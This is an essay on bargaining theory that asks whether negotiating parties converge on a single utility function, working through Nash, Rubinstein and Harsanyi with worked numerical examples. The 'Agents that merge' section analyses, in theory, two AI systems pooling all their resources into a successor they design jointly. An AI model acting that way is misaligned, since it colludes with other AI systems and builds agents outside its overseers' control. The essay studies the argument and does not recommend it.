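# Whether bargaining turns conflicting preferences into a single utility function

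## The question and the concepts it needs

Bargaining theory is the part of economics and game theory that studies how parties who want different things settle on a joint choice. Two people who run a household or a company together might look like one person with one set of goals to an onlooker who saw only their joint choices. Economists call this imagined person a representative agent. One question in bargaining theory is whether such an agent exists once the parties have settled. The question applies to couples, firms and markets, and also to a single person with conflicting aims.

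*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that bargaining pushes a group towards a single utility function. It gives a small example in which John and David must order one pizza to share. Both like plain cheese least and sausage best, but they disagree about how to rank the options in between.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
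| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose they order together every week from a menu that changes. Could a single column of numbers, different from either person's own, predict every order?

### Preference, utility and the four axioms

An agent prefers one option to another when she takes it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred option always has the higher number. If the numbers do only that, they show the order of the options but not the distances between them. John's preference for pepperoni over mushroom can be represented by 3 and 2 or equally well by 300 and 2.

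Lotteries can be used to measure how far apart options are on a person's utility scale. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares which she gets. If that chance is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's utility is 0.75. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes.

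This procedure takes for granted that she judges lotteries by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what her preferences must be like for that to hold. They need to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. An investor who can rank any two portfolios meets this condition for portfolios.
- Transitivity: if she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
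- Continuity: when one option lies between two others in her ranking, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the one in the middle. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill accept a minute chance of death for a small gain, so even death does not lie infinitely far down their scale.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two options, with the same probability, leaves the preference between them unchanged. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

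An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as an expected-utility maximizer, meaning that there is a single utility function whose expected value is always highest for the lottery she likes best. The converse also holds, so violating even one axiom rules out such a function.

People do violate independence, and the economist Maurice Allais found the standard example in the early 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. The safe option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the safe option. If tickets 35 to 100 are then changed to pay nothing under either option, many of them switch to the risky one, although the change is the same for both. Decision theorists still disagree about whether switching is a mistake. This disagreement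 matters for groups because a group can have reasons of its own for violating independence.

The theorem does not fix the scale of the utility function. Multiplying all of John's numbers by ten, or adding five to each, gives new numbers that represent the same preferences. The table therefore does not show that sausage, or anything else, pleases John exactly as much as it pleases David, and "the sum of their utilities" has no meaning until someone fixes the units. A group utility function therefore needs weights, which are non-negative numbers that multiply the members' utilities before they are added. The choice of weights determines how much each member's wishes count.

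### Conflict, gaps and cycles

Writers on this subject apply the phrase "inconsistent preferences" to three different situations.

One kind of conflict is between agents. John and David each have a ranking that is consistent by every standard of decision theory, but their rankings differ.

Another is a gap within one agent, which economists call incomplete preferences. The agent neither ranks two options nor judges them equally good. For example, a person may have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. A gap is easy to confuse with indifference, but the pizza example shows the difference. Suppose that John and David already have a pizza and that each can veto any exchange for another. As a pair, they will exchange mushroom for pepperoni. They will not exchange anchovy for either of those toppings, or either of those for anchovy,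 because one of them always objects. If refusing to trade in either direction meant that two toppings had equal utility, anchovy would equal both mushroom and pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni. But the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom, so no utility function fits its preferences.

The remaining situation is a cycle within one agent, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes how a trader can exploit these preferences. The agent starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back. She ends up with what she began with and less money. This is called a money pump because the trader can repeat the cycle and take more money each time.

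Gaps and cycles in preferences both rule out a utility function, but they are not equally damaging. The veto-holding pair cannot trade in a circle, because every exchange it accepts makes both men better off. Gustafsson argues that money pumps can defend all the expected-utility axioms, including completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers resist completeness because they think rationality constrains the judgments an agent has but does not oblige her to have one about everything. A weaker requirement, that she could fill her gaps without breaking any of the other rules, has wider support. The gaps also disappear if preference is defined as whatever an agent picks, since she always ends up picking something. John and David's vetoes then count as a preference for the current option, and this definition obscures the interesting facts about the pair.

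### What bargainers can reach, and what they settle on

Suppose the shop runs out of sausage, which makes the conflict stronger. Each remaining topping gives a pair of utilities, with John's first: cheese (0, 0), mushroom (2, 1), pepperoni (3, 2), anchovy (1, 3). The two can also toss a coin. A fair toss between pepperoni and anchovy gives expected utilities of (2, 2.5), halfway along the line between the two points. The feasible set contains every utility pair they can reach, with or without a lottery. Lotteries fill in the line between any two feasible points, so the set is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes.

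The disagreement point is what the parties get if they fail to agree. Here it is the default cheese pizza, at (0, 0). An agreement is Pareto-optimal if no change to it would make one party better off without making another worse off. Mushroom is not Pareto-optimal, since both men prefer pepperoni. Pepperoni, anchovy and the lotteries between them are all Pareto-optimal, so Pareto-optimality alone does not determine what the men will order.

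A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement for each feasible set and disagreement point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the best-known one from a few conditions. The parties do not accept an agreement when another would be better for both. If the situation is the same for both once their utilities are suitably scaled, they gain equally. If they would settle on an agreement, they still settle on it when some of the others are no longer possible. The answer must not depend on the scales of the two utility functions, since these are arbitrary. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For the pizza, the product is 6 for pepperoni, 3 for anchovy and 5 for the fair coin toss, and no other lottery reaches 6, so they order pepperoni.

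The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because if one did, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetrical between the parties and has (1, 1) on its edge. The equal-gains condition picks (1, 1) from that square, and removing the options outside the feasible set does not change the choice.

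Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns five small objects, and Jack, who owns four. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 in utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill had kept the ball, the gains would have been 14 and 4, which have a higher sum (18 instead of 17) but a lower product (56). The higher sum doesn't matter, because tripling Jack's numbers would reverse the comparison of sums but not the comparison of products.

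These conditions describe the outcome of bargaining but not the process. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the process as a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and the other accepts or refuses. Suppose that each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal to either player by the same factor δ, a little below 1. A proposer then offers just enough that the other player gains nothing by refusing and making a counterproposal one round later. If (u₁, u₂) are the players' utilities from player 1's proposal and (v₁, v₂) are their utilities from player 2's, then u₂ = δv₂ and v₁ = δu₁, so u₁u₂ = v₁v₂. As δ approaches 1, the two proposals converge. Because both are efficient and their products are equal, they can only converge to the division where the product is largest, which is the Nash solution. Binmore, Rubinstein and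 Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, established this limit for impatient players and for players who fear that the talks will break down.

If both players value a share in proportion to its size, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the pie, which is about 0.53 when δ is 0.9 and close to half when δ is close to 1. If one player is more patient, that player gets more.

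### Three strengths of convergence

"The parties converge on a single utility function" can mean at least three things, and an argument for a weaker reading does not establish a stronger one.

On the weakest reading, the claim is that a particular agreement maximizes some function. This is true of pepperoni but nearly trivial, because any single choice maximizes the function that gives 1 to the thing chosen and 0 to everything else. The claim becomes informative when the function has to be a weighted sum of the members' own utilities. Pepperoni also meets this condition, because a third of John's utility plus half of David's is 2 for pepperoni and less for everything else on the reduced menu.

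A more demanding reading is that the pair maximizes the same function in every choice, whatever the menu, including choices between lotteries. Only then is the pair an expected-utility maximizer. An observer who had worked out the function from last month's orders could predict next month's if the function had not changed.

That proviso marks the most ambitious reading, in which the function stays fixed as time passes and information arrives. A couple might be consistent on any one evening and still follow a different function next year, because one of them proved the better forecaster and gained influence, or because one of them cares less about the distant future. Wentworth and Lorell describe contracts under which subagents (parts of a larger system, each with its own preferences) "converge to a single utility maximizer". They add that if values shift over time or with new information,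 the contract would probably have to specify a policy rather than a fixed ranking.

### The argument in six premises

The case for convergence, in the form that would justify the ambitious reading, needs all of the following:

1. The parties reach a Pareto-optimal agreement.
2. The feasible set is convex, so the agreement maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities.
3. The same weights govern later choices.
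4. The group treats lotteries as an expected-utility maximizer does.
5. The members share probabilities and discount rates (the rates at which they mark down benefits that come later).
6. The parties can learn each other's utilities and keep the agreement.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply the informative form of the modest reading. Nash assumed premise 1, reasoning that each party wants as much as possible from the bargain. But it may not hold even when the players are rational and fully informed. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys the games that followed Rubinstein's and includes one in which such players may waste part of the pie. If each round of delay takes the same fixed amount from each player, and that amount is at most a third of the pie, in some equilibria they refuse offers before they agree. Making the rounds very short does not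 always remove the delay. Premise 2 follows from geometry once lotteries are allowed. The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem also derives a weighted sum, but from axioms about the group's preferences.

Premise 3 extends the argument from one choice to many, but nothing in Nash's conditions supports it. His rule applies separately to each pair of feasible set and disagreement point. The weights that fit the pepperoni order, a third and a half, are the reciprocals of the two men's gains from it, 3 and 2. A different menu would produce different gains, and so different weights.

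Premise 4 would be redundant if the group always maximized one weighted sum of its members' expected utilities and the members agreed on the probabilities, because the group would then satisfy independence automatically. But it is debatable whether a group would want to choose this way. Two parents with one indivisible treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright, whereas an expected-utility maximizer never ranks a lottery above all of its prizes.

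Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their own argument relies on part of premise 5. If John and David expect different offers, there may be no contract that both find attractive, although their disagreement also gives them something to bet on.

Nash's idealization included Premise 6 from the start. He supposed that each bargainer had "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", and that the two would carry out whatever they agreed. Real bargainers have to ask each other what they prefer, and David can say that he cannot stand pepperoni even if that isn't true.

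## Why an efficient agreement maximizes a weighted sum of utilities

Premises 1 and 2 concern a single agreement. If that agreement is Pareto-optimal and the feasible set is convex, there are weights for which no other feasible agreement has a higher weighted sum of utilities. The proof uses only school geometry.

### The line through the agreement

On a graph with party 1's utility on the horizontal axis and party 2's on the vertical axis, the feasible set is a region and the Pareto-optimal agreement A is a point in it. Both parties would do better at any point in the quadrant above and to the right of A, so no point there is feasible, because A is Pareto-optimal. The feasible set and this quadrant are both convex and do not overlap, and a straight line can always separate two such sets.

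To see why, we shift the quadrant slightly up and to the right to leave a gap between it and the feasible set. We then join the two sets by the shortest possible segment and draw the line perpendicular to it through its midpoint. If the feasible set crossed this line, then because the set is convex, it would contain the whole straight path from its own end of the segment to the crossing point. Points near the start of that path would be closer to the quadrant than the start itself, which is impossible because the segment is the shortest one. The same reasoning shows that the quadrant doesn't cross the line. As the shift shrinks to zero, the gap closes at A, and some sequence of the separating lines converges to a line through A, with the feasible set on one side and the quadrant on the other.

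Such a line has an equation of the form w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ = c. The weighted sum equals c at A and is at most c everywhere in the feasible set, so A maximizes it. Neither weight can be negative. The quadrant extends without limit to the right, so if w₁ were negative, points far enough to the right would have a weighted sum below c, which would put them on the same side of the line as the feasible set. With three or more parties, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart, a hyperplane, replaces the line, so mathematicians call this the supporting-hyperplane argument.

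The converse is easier to prove. Suppose that all the weights are positive and that agreement A has the highest weighted sum of utilities of any feasible agreement. If another feasible agreement gave one party more utility and nobody less, its weighted sum would be higher than A's, which is impossible. So A is Pareto-optimal.

For example, suppose the parties can reach any pair of non-negative utilities with u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1, and they agree on (0.6, 0.8). The slope of the arc is −u₁/u₂, or −0.75 at this point, so raising party 1's utility by 0.01 lowers party 2's by about 0.0075. A line along which the weighted sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ is constant has slope −w₁/w₂. This must equal the arc's slope for the agreement to maximize the sum, so the weights must be in the ratio 3 to 4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is 1 at the agreement and 0.99 at the even split (0.707, 0.707). If the parties had agreed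 on the even split instead, the slope would have been −1 and the weights equal. With both weights set to 1, the sum is 1.414 at the even split and 1.4 at (0.6, 0.8).

In both cases the weights come from the agreement. The proof does not depend on how the parties reached A, so they need not have used a weighted sum to choose it. Nash's rule, for example, maximizes the product of the parties' gains, and its result still maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities.

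The argument also holds approximately when premise 1 fails slightly. If delay reduces each party's gain over the disagreement point by 5 per cent, the weighted sum of gains is 5 per cent below its maximum, whatever the weights. An observer who treats the parties as maximizers will be only slightly wrong about this decision.

### When a weight is zero

The proof allows a weight of zero, but the converse does not. On the quarter circle, the agreement (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but it maximizes a weighted sum only if party 2's weight is zero, because the arc is vertical there. With a zero weight, however, a wasteful agreement can also maximize the sum. Suppose the pizza shop, still out of sausage, adds an olive pizza worth 3 to John and 1 to David. If David's weight is zero, olive and pepperoni both maximize the sum, although John likes them equally and David prefers pepperoni.

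*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agreement is Pareto-optimal exactly when it can be selected by maximizing weighted sums of utilities in rounds. Each round after the first uses new weights and considers only the agreements that tied for first place in the round before. Early rounds may give some parties zero weight, but the last must give everyone a positive weight. In the pizza example, the first round keeps olive and pepperoni, and the second removes olive.

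A group that ranked all its options by John's utility, using David's only to break ties, would not be an expected-utility maximizer. It would violate continuity, because no gain for David could make up for even the smallest loss to John. But this is a marginal case. As Che and colleagues recount, Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that agreements that maximize a sum with positive weights come as close as we like to any Pareto-optimal agreement. On the quarter circle, weights of 1 and 0.01 give about (0.99995, 0.01). Parties who follow Nash's rule never need a zero weight when both gain from the agreement, because the reciprocals of their gains are positive and always work as weights.

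### What lotteries contribute

Premise 2 usually rests on lotteries. If the parties can randomize between any two agreements, the feasible set includes every point on the straight line between them, which makes it convex. This assumes that each party maximizes expected utility and that both accept the same probabilities. If David made the choices that Allais described, which violate expected utility theory, the value he put on a coin toss between two agreements might not lie on that line.

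Che and colleagues point out that the set is convex even without lotteries if the parties choose from a convex range of options and their utility functions are concave. One example is splitting a divisible good when each extra unit adds no more to a person's utility than the one before.

The argument can fail when neither condition holds. Suppose a couple must choose where to live for the rest of their lives and would never leave the choice to chance. The city gives them utilities of (10, 0), the country gives (0, 10) and a suburb gives (4, 4). The suburb is Pareto-optimal because either alternative would be worse for one of them, but no weights give it the highest weighted sum. Its weighted sum is 4(w₁ + w₂), while the city's is 10w₁ and the country's is 10w₂. The larger of those two is at least their average, 5(w₁ + w₂).

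If the couple were willing to toss a coin between the city and the country, each would expect a utility of 5, and the suburb would no longer be Pareto-optimal. Because they refuse to gamble, the suburb is an efficient compromise even though it doesn't maximize any weighted sum of their utilities. It does maximize Nash's product, which is 16 for the suburb and 0 for the other two places.

### Corners and flat stretches

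On the quarter circle, every agreement maximizes the weighted sum for exactly one ratio of weights, and every ratio leads to exactly one agreement. Neither is true of the pizza menu without sausage or olive, where the Pareto-optimal agreements form a line segment from anchovy at (1, 3) to pepperoni at (3, 2), with a corner at each end.

Many lines can touch the set at a corner without cutting into it. Pepperoni has the highest weighted sum as long as David's weight is no more than twice John's, so an observer who sees the pair order pepperoni can infer only that the weights meet this condition. The weights derived from Nash's solution, a third and a half, meet it, but so do many others, including equal weights.

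On the flat stretch, the observer can identify the weights but not predict the choice. Suppose the pair toss a fair coin between pepperoni and anchovy, which gives (2, 2.5). The only weights that fit are in the ratio 1 to 2. With weights of 1 and 2, the sum is 7 for the coin toss, for pepperoni, for anchovy and for every other lottery between them, so it cannot explain why they chose the fair toss. The predicted choice is also very sensitive to the weights. If John's weight is 1 and David's is 1.9, pepperoni has the higher sum, 6.8 to 6.7. If David's is 2.1, anchovy does, 7.3 to 7.2. The whole frontier is flat when two people share a cake and each values a slice in proportion to its size.

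### Harsanyi's theorem

All the weights so far were fitted to one agreement. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a single set of weights that covers every choice between lotteries, but he needed much stronger assumptions. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with these premises:

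- The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
- Each member's ranking satisfies them too.
- If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it.

The group therefore maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with positive weights that are the same for every lottery. Greaves writes the result as an unweighted sum and chooses each person's utility scale to fit, which is equivalent to choosing the weights.

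This is a sketch of the proof for John and David. If John's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, and David's is too, then both men are indifferent between the lotteries. By the third premise, the pair is also indifferent. The pair's utility for a lottery therefore depends only on the two men's expected utilities.

If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each man's expected utility is halfway between his utilities from the two. By the first premise, the same is true of the pair's utility. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. The pair's utility must therefore be a linear function of the two men's utilities. It equals John's utility times one number, plus David's times another, plus a constant that has no effect on choices. The third premise makes these weights positive, because a change that helps one man and leaves the other as he was has to count as an improvement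 for the pair. Harsanyi noted that his original postulates needed a further one to exclude negative weights.

Suppose the couple choosing a home jointly rank the suburb above both the city and the country. If they also maximize expected utility as a couple, they must rank the suburb above a coin toss between the other two, since a lottery is never worth more than its best prize. But each partner prefers the toss, which has an expected utility of 5, to the suburb, which has a utility of 4. To keep their joint ranking, they have to give up either the expected-utility axioms or the rule that the couple follows its members' preferences when they agree.

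Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a group already maximizes a utility function, and identifies what that function must be if the group respects unanimous preferences. It therefore cannot show that bargaining turns a group of rational agents into a utility maximizer, although it is sometimes used to argue that such groups become one.

The premise was more natural in its original setting. Harsanyi used "social" preferences to mean one individual's judgments about social welfare, and it is reasonable to ask a single judge to be consistent. He took his axioms from the economist Jacob Marschak and acknowledged that people sometimes violate them, for instance because they love danger. In such cases, he proposed using the preferences a person would have with perfect information and perfect logic. A moral theorist can use these idealized preferences, but someone predicting what John and David will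 order next week cannot, because the order depends on their actual preferences.

### What the numbers measure

Harsanyi believed that his theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem is about utilities derived from choices between lotteries, which are a different quantity from well-being. These utilities rank outcomes in the same order as well-being does, but the distances between outcomes may differ. If a person accepts only very favourable odds because she is cautious, for example, her utility numbers will reflect that caution as well as her well-being.

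For example, suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives two people well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 49 each. A utilitarian who adds up well-being will choose the first policy, because its total is 100 rather than 98. A group that follows Harsanyi's formula with equal weights will choose the second, because its utilities sum to 14 rather than 10.

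Harsanyi replied that Sen accepted the utilitarian formula for choosing policies but refused to call it utilitarian. Greaves thinks Harsanyi failed to grasp the objection, but she defends him on other grounds. She argues that before decision theory existed, "well-being" had no definite meaning when applied to the distances between levels of well-being. Similarly, if one cubic package is twice as big as another, whether it needs a doorway twice as wide depends on whether "twice as big" refers to length, area or volume. In her view, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning and then showed that utilitarianism is true on that meaning.

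Her defence depends on a tentative claim about language. If "well-being" already had a definite scale that differed from the one based on lotteries, by her account Harsanyi would have proved utilitarianism false. She also accepts the separate criticism that utilities derived from each person's own choices have no common unit, so the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

The dispute matters much more for whether a group ought to maximize such a sum than for whether the group can be predicted as a single agent, because the right utilities for prediction are the ones that record how people choose under risk. Sen himself granted their "obvious importance for predicting individual or social choice under uncertainty", in a passage that Greaves quotes.

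### Agents that merge

In debates about AI, the frontier argument also appears as a claim about mergers. Suppose that two AI systems with different utility functions can hand over all their resources to a successor that they design together. If a design is not Pareto-optimal, another is better for one system and no worse for the other, so they have reason to change it. They bargain over which Pareto-optimal design to choose. The design they choose maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities, so they can achieve the same result by building a successor that maximizes this sum.

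This version is more promising than the pizza example because the systems bargain only once, over everything the successor will ever do. The weights they build into it will therefore apply to all its decisions.

The conclusion needs a qualification where the frontier has a straight stretch. If the systems want a point in the middle of the stretch, a successor with the matching weights would be indifferent between that point and every other on the stretch, though the systems themselves are not. They could instead toss a weighted coin to decide which end the successor will aim for, which gives each system the same expected utility as the agreed point. But a single weighted sum may not be enough to make the successor aim for that end. If the stretch runs smoothly into a curve, any weights that fit its end point also fit the rest of the stretch, so the successor needs a second set of weights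 to break the tie. If the stretch ends at a corner, the systems can choose weights that fit the corner but not the rest of the stretch. Equal weights do this for pepperoni, whereas weights of 1 and 2 would leave the successor indifferent along the whole stretch.

A more serious objection is that the argument assumes the parties can build any successor they can describe and rely on it to do what they agreed. A married couple could make efficient decisions by letting one spouse decide everything and give due weight to the other's wishes. But the other spouse has good reason to refuse, because the one in charge might stop considering those wishes. Couples therefore tend to divide responsibilities, and countries divide powers. Decisions made separately sometimes clash, and when a different combination would have been better for everyone, the result doesn't maximize any weighted sum of their utilities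 with positive weights.

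## Whether the same weights govern the next decision

Premise 3 is that the weights behind one agreement also govern the next. Under Nash's rule the weights usually change, and parties who settle each decision separately lose something as a result.

### The weights behind a Nash agreement

The weights that fitted the pepperoni order were the reciprocals of the two men's gains, and weights chosen this way fit any agreement that Nash's rule picks. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the rule gives the parties utilities of a and b. The parties could use a lottery to move a small fraction ε of the way towards any other feasible agreement, with utilities x and y. This would change the product of their gains by about ε[b(x − a) + a(y − b)], which cannot be positive because ab is already the largest product. Dividing by εab gives x/a + y/b ≤ 2. The Nash agreement reaches 2, so it maximizes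 the weighted sum with weights 1/a and 1/b, and the party that gains more has the smaller weight.

On the quarter circle u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1, Nash's rule picks the even split, (0.71, 0.71), so the weights are equal. Suppose party 1 has twice as much at stake in the next decision, which stretches the quarter circle to twice its width, u₁²/4 + u₂² ≤ 1. Nash's rule now picks (1.41, 0.71), where the product of the utilities is largest and the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. An observer who expected equal weights again would predict (1.79, 0.45), which has the highest unweighted sum.

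The weights change because Nash required the answer not to depend on the scale of either party's utility function. Doubling all of party 1's numbers turns the round problem into the stretched one, and Nash's rule gives the same answer whether party 1 has changed its units or has more to gain. In this example the units are the same in both problems, so party 1 does have more to gain in the stretched problem. It is indifferent between a utility of 1 for certain in the round problem and an even chance of 2 or 0 in the stretched one.

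### One plan for both problems

Suppose the parties do not yet know which of the two problems they will face, and both consider them equally likely. If they wait to find out and then apply Nash's rule, their expected utilities are 1.06 and 0.71.

They can do better by trading across the two problems. In the round problem, party 1 can give up 0.01 of utility from the even split, which raises party 2's utility by about 0.01. In return, party 2 can give up 0.0075 in the stretched problem, which raises party 1's utility by about 0.015. Both then have higher expected utility. Such a trade is possible whenever the weights in the two problems are in different ratios, so an efficient plan has to use the same ratio in both.

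If the parties apply Nash's rule once, to the whole plan, the weights are about 0.67 to 1.

| | Round problem | Stretched problem | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate bargains | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0.71) | (1.06, 0.71) |
| One bargain over a plan | (0.55, 0.83) | (1.60, 0.60) | (1.08, 0.72) |

The plan is worth only about 1.5 per cent more to party 1 and 1.3 per cent more to party 2. If party 1's stakes in the stretched problem were ten times its stakes in the round problem, instead of twice, the gains would be about 13 per cent for party 1 and 6 per cent for party 2.

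Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves the same point for agents in distant parts of the universe who can never communicate. He examines the idea that these agents might still gain by acting partly on one another's values, because each agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents choose. He shows that their combined actions are Pareto-optimal only if all who cooperate maximize the same weighted sum of utilities.

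Planning ahead therefore supports premise 3, but only for the decisions that the plan covers. The weights also depend on how likely the parties think each problem is. If the stretched problem had a 90 per cent chance, the weights would be about 0.53 to 1. The parties also have to keep to the plan when they learn which problem they face, even though in the round problem party 1 gets 0.55 under the plan and would get 0.71 from a fresh bargain.

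### A single ranking with changing weights

Under Nash's rule, the parties maximize the product of their gains in both problems, and an observer who knew this could predict both agreements. The weights describe only the trade-off between the parties' utilities at the agreement they reach. Similarly, a shopper with stable tastes will give up more tea for a packet of coffee when she has plenty of tea than when she has little.

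This consistency comes from Nash's condition that parties who would settle on an agreement would still choose it if other options disappeared. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, which differs from the independence axiom about lotteries.

Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, treat agreements as economists treat purchases. A group that settles on x when y was also possible reveals that it ranks x above y. They show that a bargaining solution picks the top option of some such ranking exactly when it satisfies Nash's condition, which rules out contradictory choices. Suppose a group chose x from one set and y from another, although both sets contained both options. The overlap of the two sets also contains both, so the condition would require the group to choose both x and y from the overlap,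 but a solution picks only one option.

The ranking may still contain longer cycles. With two parties and Pareto-optimal agreements, Peters and Wakker rule out cycles of three but construct a cycle of four through the utility pairs (9, 1), (4, 8), (8, 4) and (1, 9). Their example depends on a rule whose choice can jump when the feasible set changes slightly. If small changes in the set can cause only small changes in the agreement, two parties cannot have a cycle of any length. They prove this by showing that any remaining cycle would lower the same party's utility at every step, so it could never return to its starting point.

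With three parties, the group's preferences can form a cycle, as in this example from the same paper. Each party is sure of a utility of 1, and only one of them can get 2. If party 1 cannot get more than 1, the rule favours party 3 over party 2. If party 2 cannot get more than 1, the rule favours party 1 over party 3, and if party 3 cannot, the rule favours party 2 over party 1. The group therefore ranks (2, 1, 1) above (1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 2) above (1, 2, 1), and (1, 2, 1) above (2, 1, 1). Requiring smooth changes does not prevent such cycles for three parties, as Peters and Wakker show by adapting an example that David Gale devised in 1960 for a consumer buying three goods. Groups of three or more need a stronger condition, the strong axiom of revealed preference, which forbids cycles of every length.

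When a solution meets these requirements, the parties reach a compromise "as if maximizing a group utility function". But this function cannot be a weighted sum with fixed weights. Peters and Wakker prove that if the group values two agreements equally, it must value any mixture of them more than either. A fixed weighted sum would value the mixture the same as the two agreements. The group therefore ranks utility pairs consistently but does not maximize expected utility, because it ranks some lotteries above all of their prizes.

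These results assume convex feasible sets, but a couple who refuse to choose where to live by lottery may face a non-convex one. Ok and Zhou (1999), in *Revealed Group Preferences on Non-Convex Choice Problems*, show that if such sets are allowed, no rule can always pick a Pareto-optimal agreement and also change smoothly as the set changes.

### When losing an unused option changes the agreement

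Other well-known solutions violate Nash's condition. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed one in 1975. It picks the Pareto-optimal agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gains, meaning the most each could gain from any feasible agreement.

In the round problem each party's maximum is 1, so this rule also picks the even split. If a regulator then forbids any agreement worth more than 0.8 to party 1, the even split is still allowed, and Nash's rule still picks it. But party 1's maximum is now 0.8, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (0.62, 0.78), where each party gets 78 per cent of its maximum. Both agreements were possible before and after the change, but the parties choose the even split before it and (0.62, 0.78) after it, so no single function of the two utilities can predict both choices.

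A defender of the rule would reply that party 1 has lost its best options and so has a weaker claim. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura, 2025) describes this as the standard criticism of Nash's condition, which requires the same choice even when shrinking the feasible set changes the balance of bargaining power. The paper weakens the condition so that it applies only when the parties' maximum utilities equal each other in both the original set and the smaller one. The regulator's cap leaves the maxima unequal, so the weaker condition permits the reversal.

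Nakamura combines this condition with standard ones, such as efficiency and equal treatment of the parties, and identifies a family of solutions. Each solution divides each party's utility by its maximum, raises the results to powers and multiplies them. The powers determine how much each party counts, and they can differ from one agreement to another. He compares this to an arbitrator consulting experts who dislike inequality. Each expert gives the agreement a cautious score, and the arbitrator accepts the highest. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are the extremes of the family. Suppose an agreement gives one party 90 per cent of its maximum and the other 40 per cent. Nash's solution counts the parties equally and scores the agreement at 0.6, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution counts only the party that is doing worse and scores it at 0.4.

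Dividing by the maxima has no effect on Nash's solution, but it makes the Kalai–Smorodinsky ranking depend on what else is on the menu.

The relative utilitarian solution also uses each party's maximum. It sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at its best feasible outcome, then maximizes the sum of the utilities instead of equalizing them. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends it as a rule that lets a group obey the expected-utility axioms within each problem. He explicitly does not require the group to have the same preferences in every problem, so his result supports convergence on a single utility function only within each problem.

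| Rule | Round problem | Stretched problem | Round problem, party 1 capped at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0.71) | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Relative utilitarian | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0.71) | (0.78, 0.62) |
| Fixed equal weights | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.79, 0.45) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The cap helps party 1 under the relative utilitarian solution because lowering party 1's maximum utility gives each unit of that utility more weight. Three of the rules agree on both original problems, so an observer could distinguish them only by seeing how the parties respond to a cap or a similar change.

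Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, consider a planner who obeys the expected-utility axioms, respects unanimous preferences and treats everyone alike. They prove that such a planner cannot both ignore people's preferences about infeasible options and rank the feasible ones the same way whatever else is on the menu. If the planner ignores infeasible options, each person's scale has to run from the worst to the best option on the current menu, so the weights change with the menu. The weights stay fixed if the scale runs from the worst to the best of all possible options.

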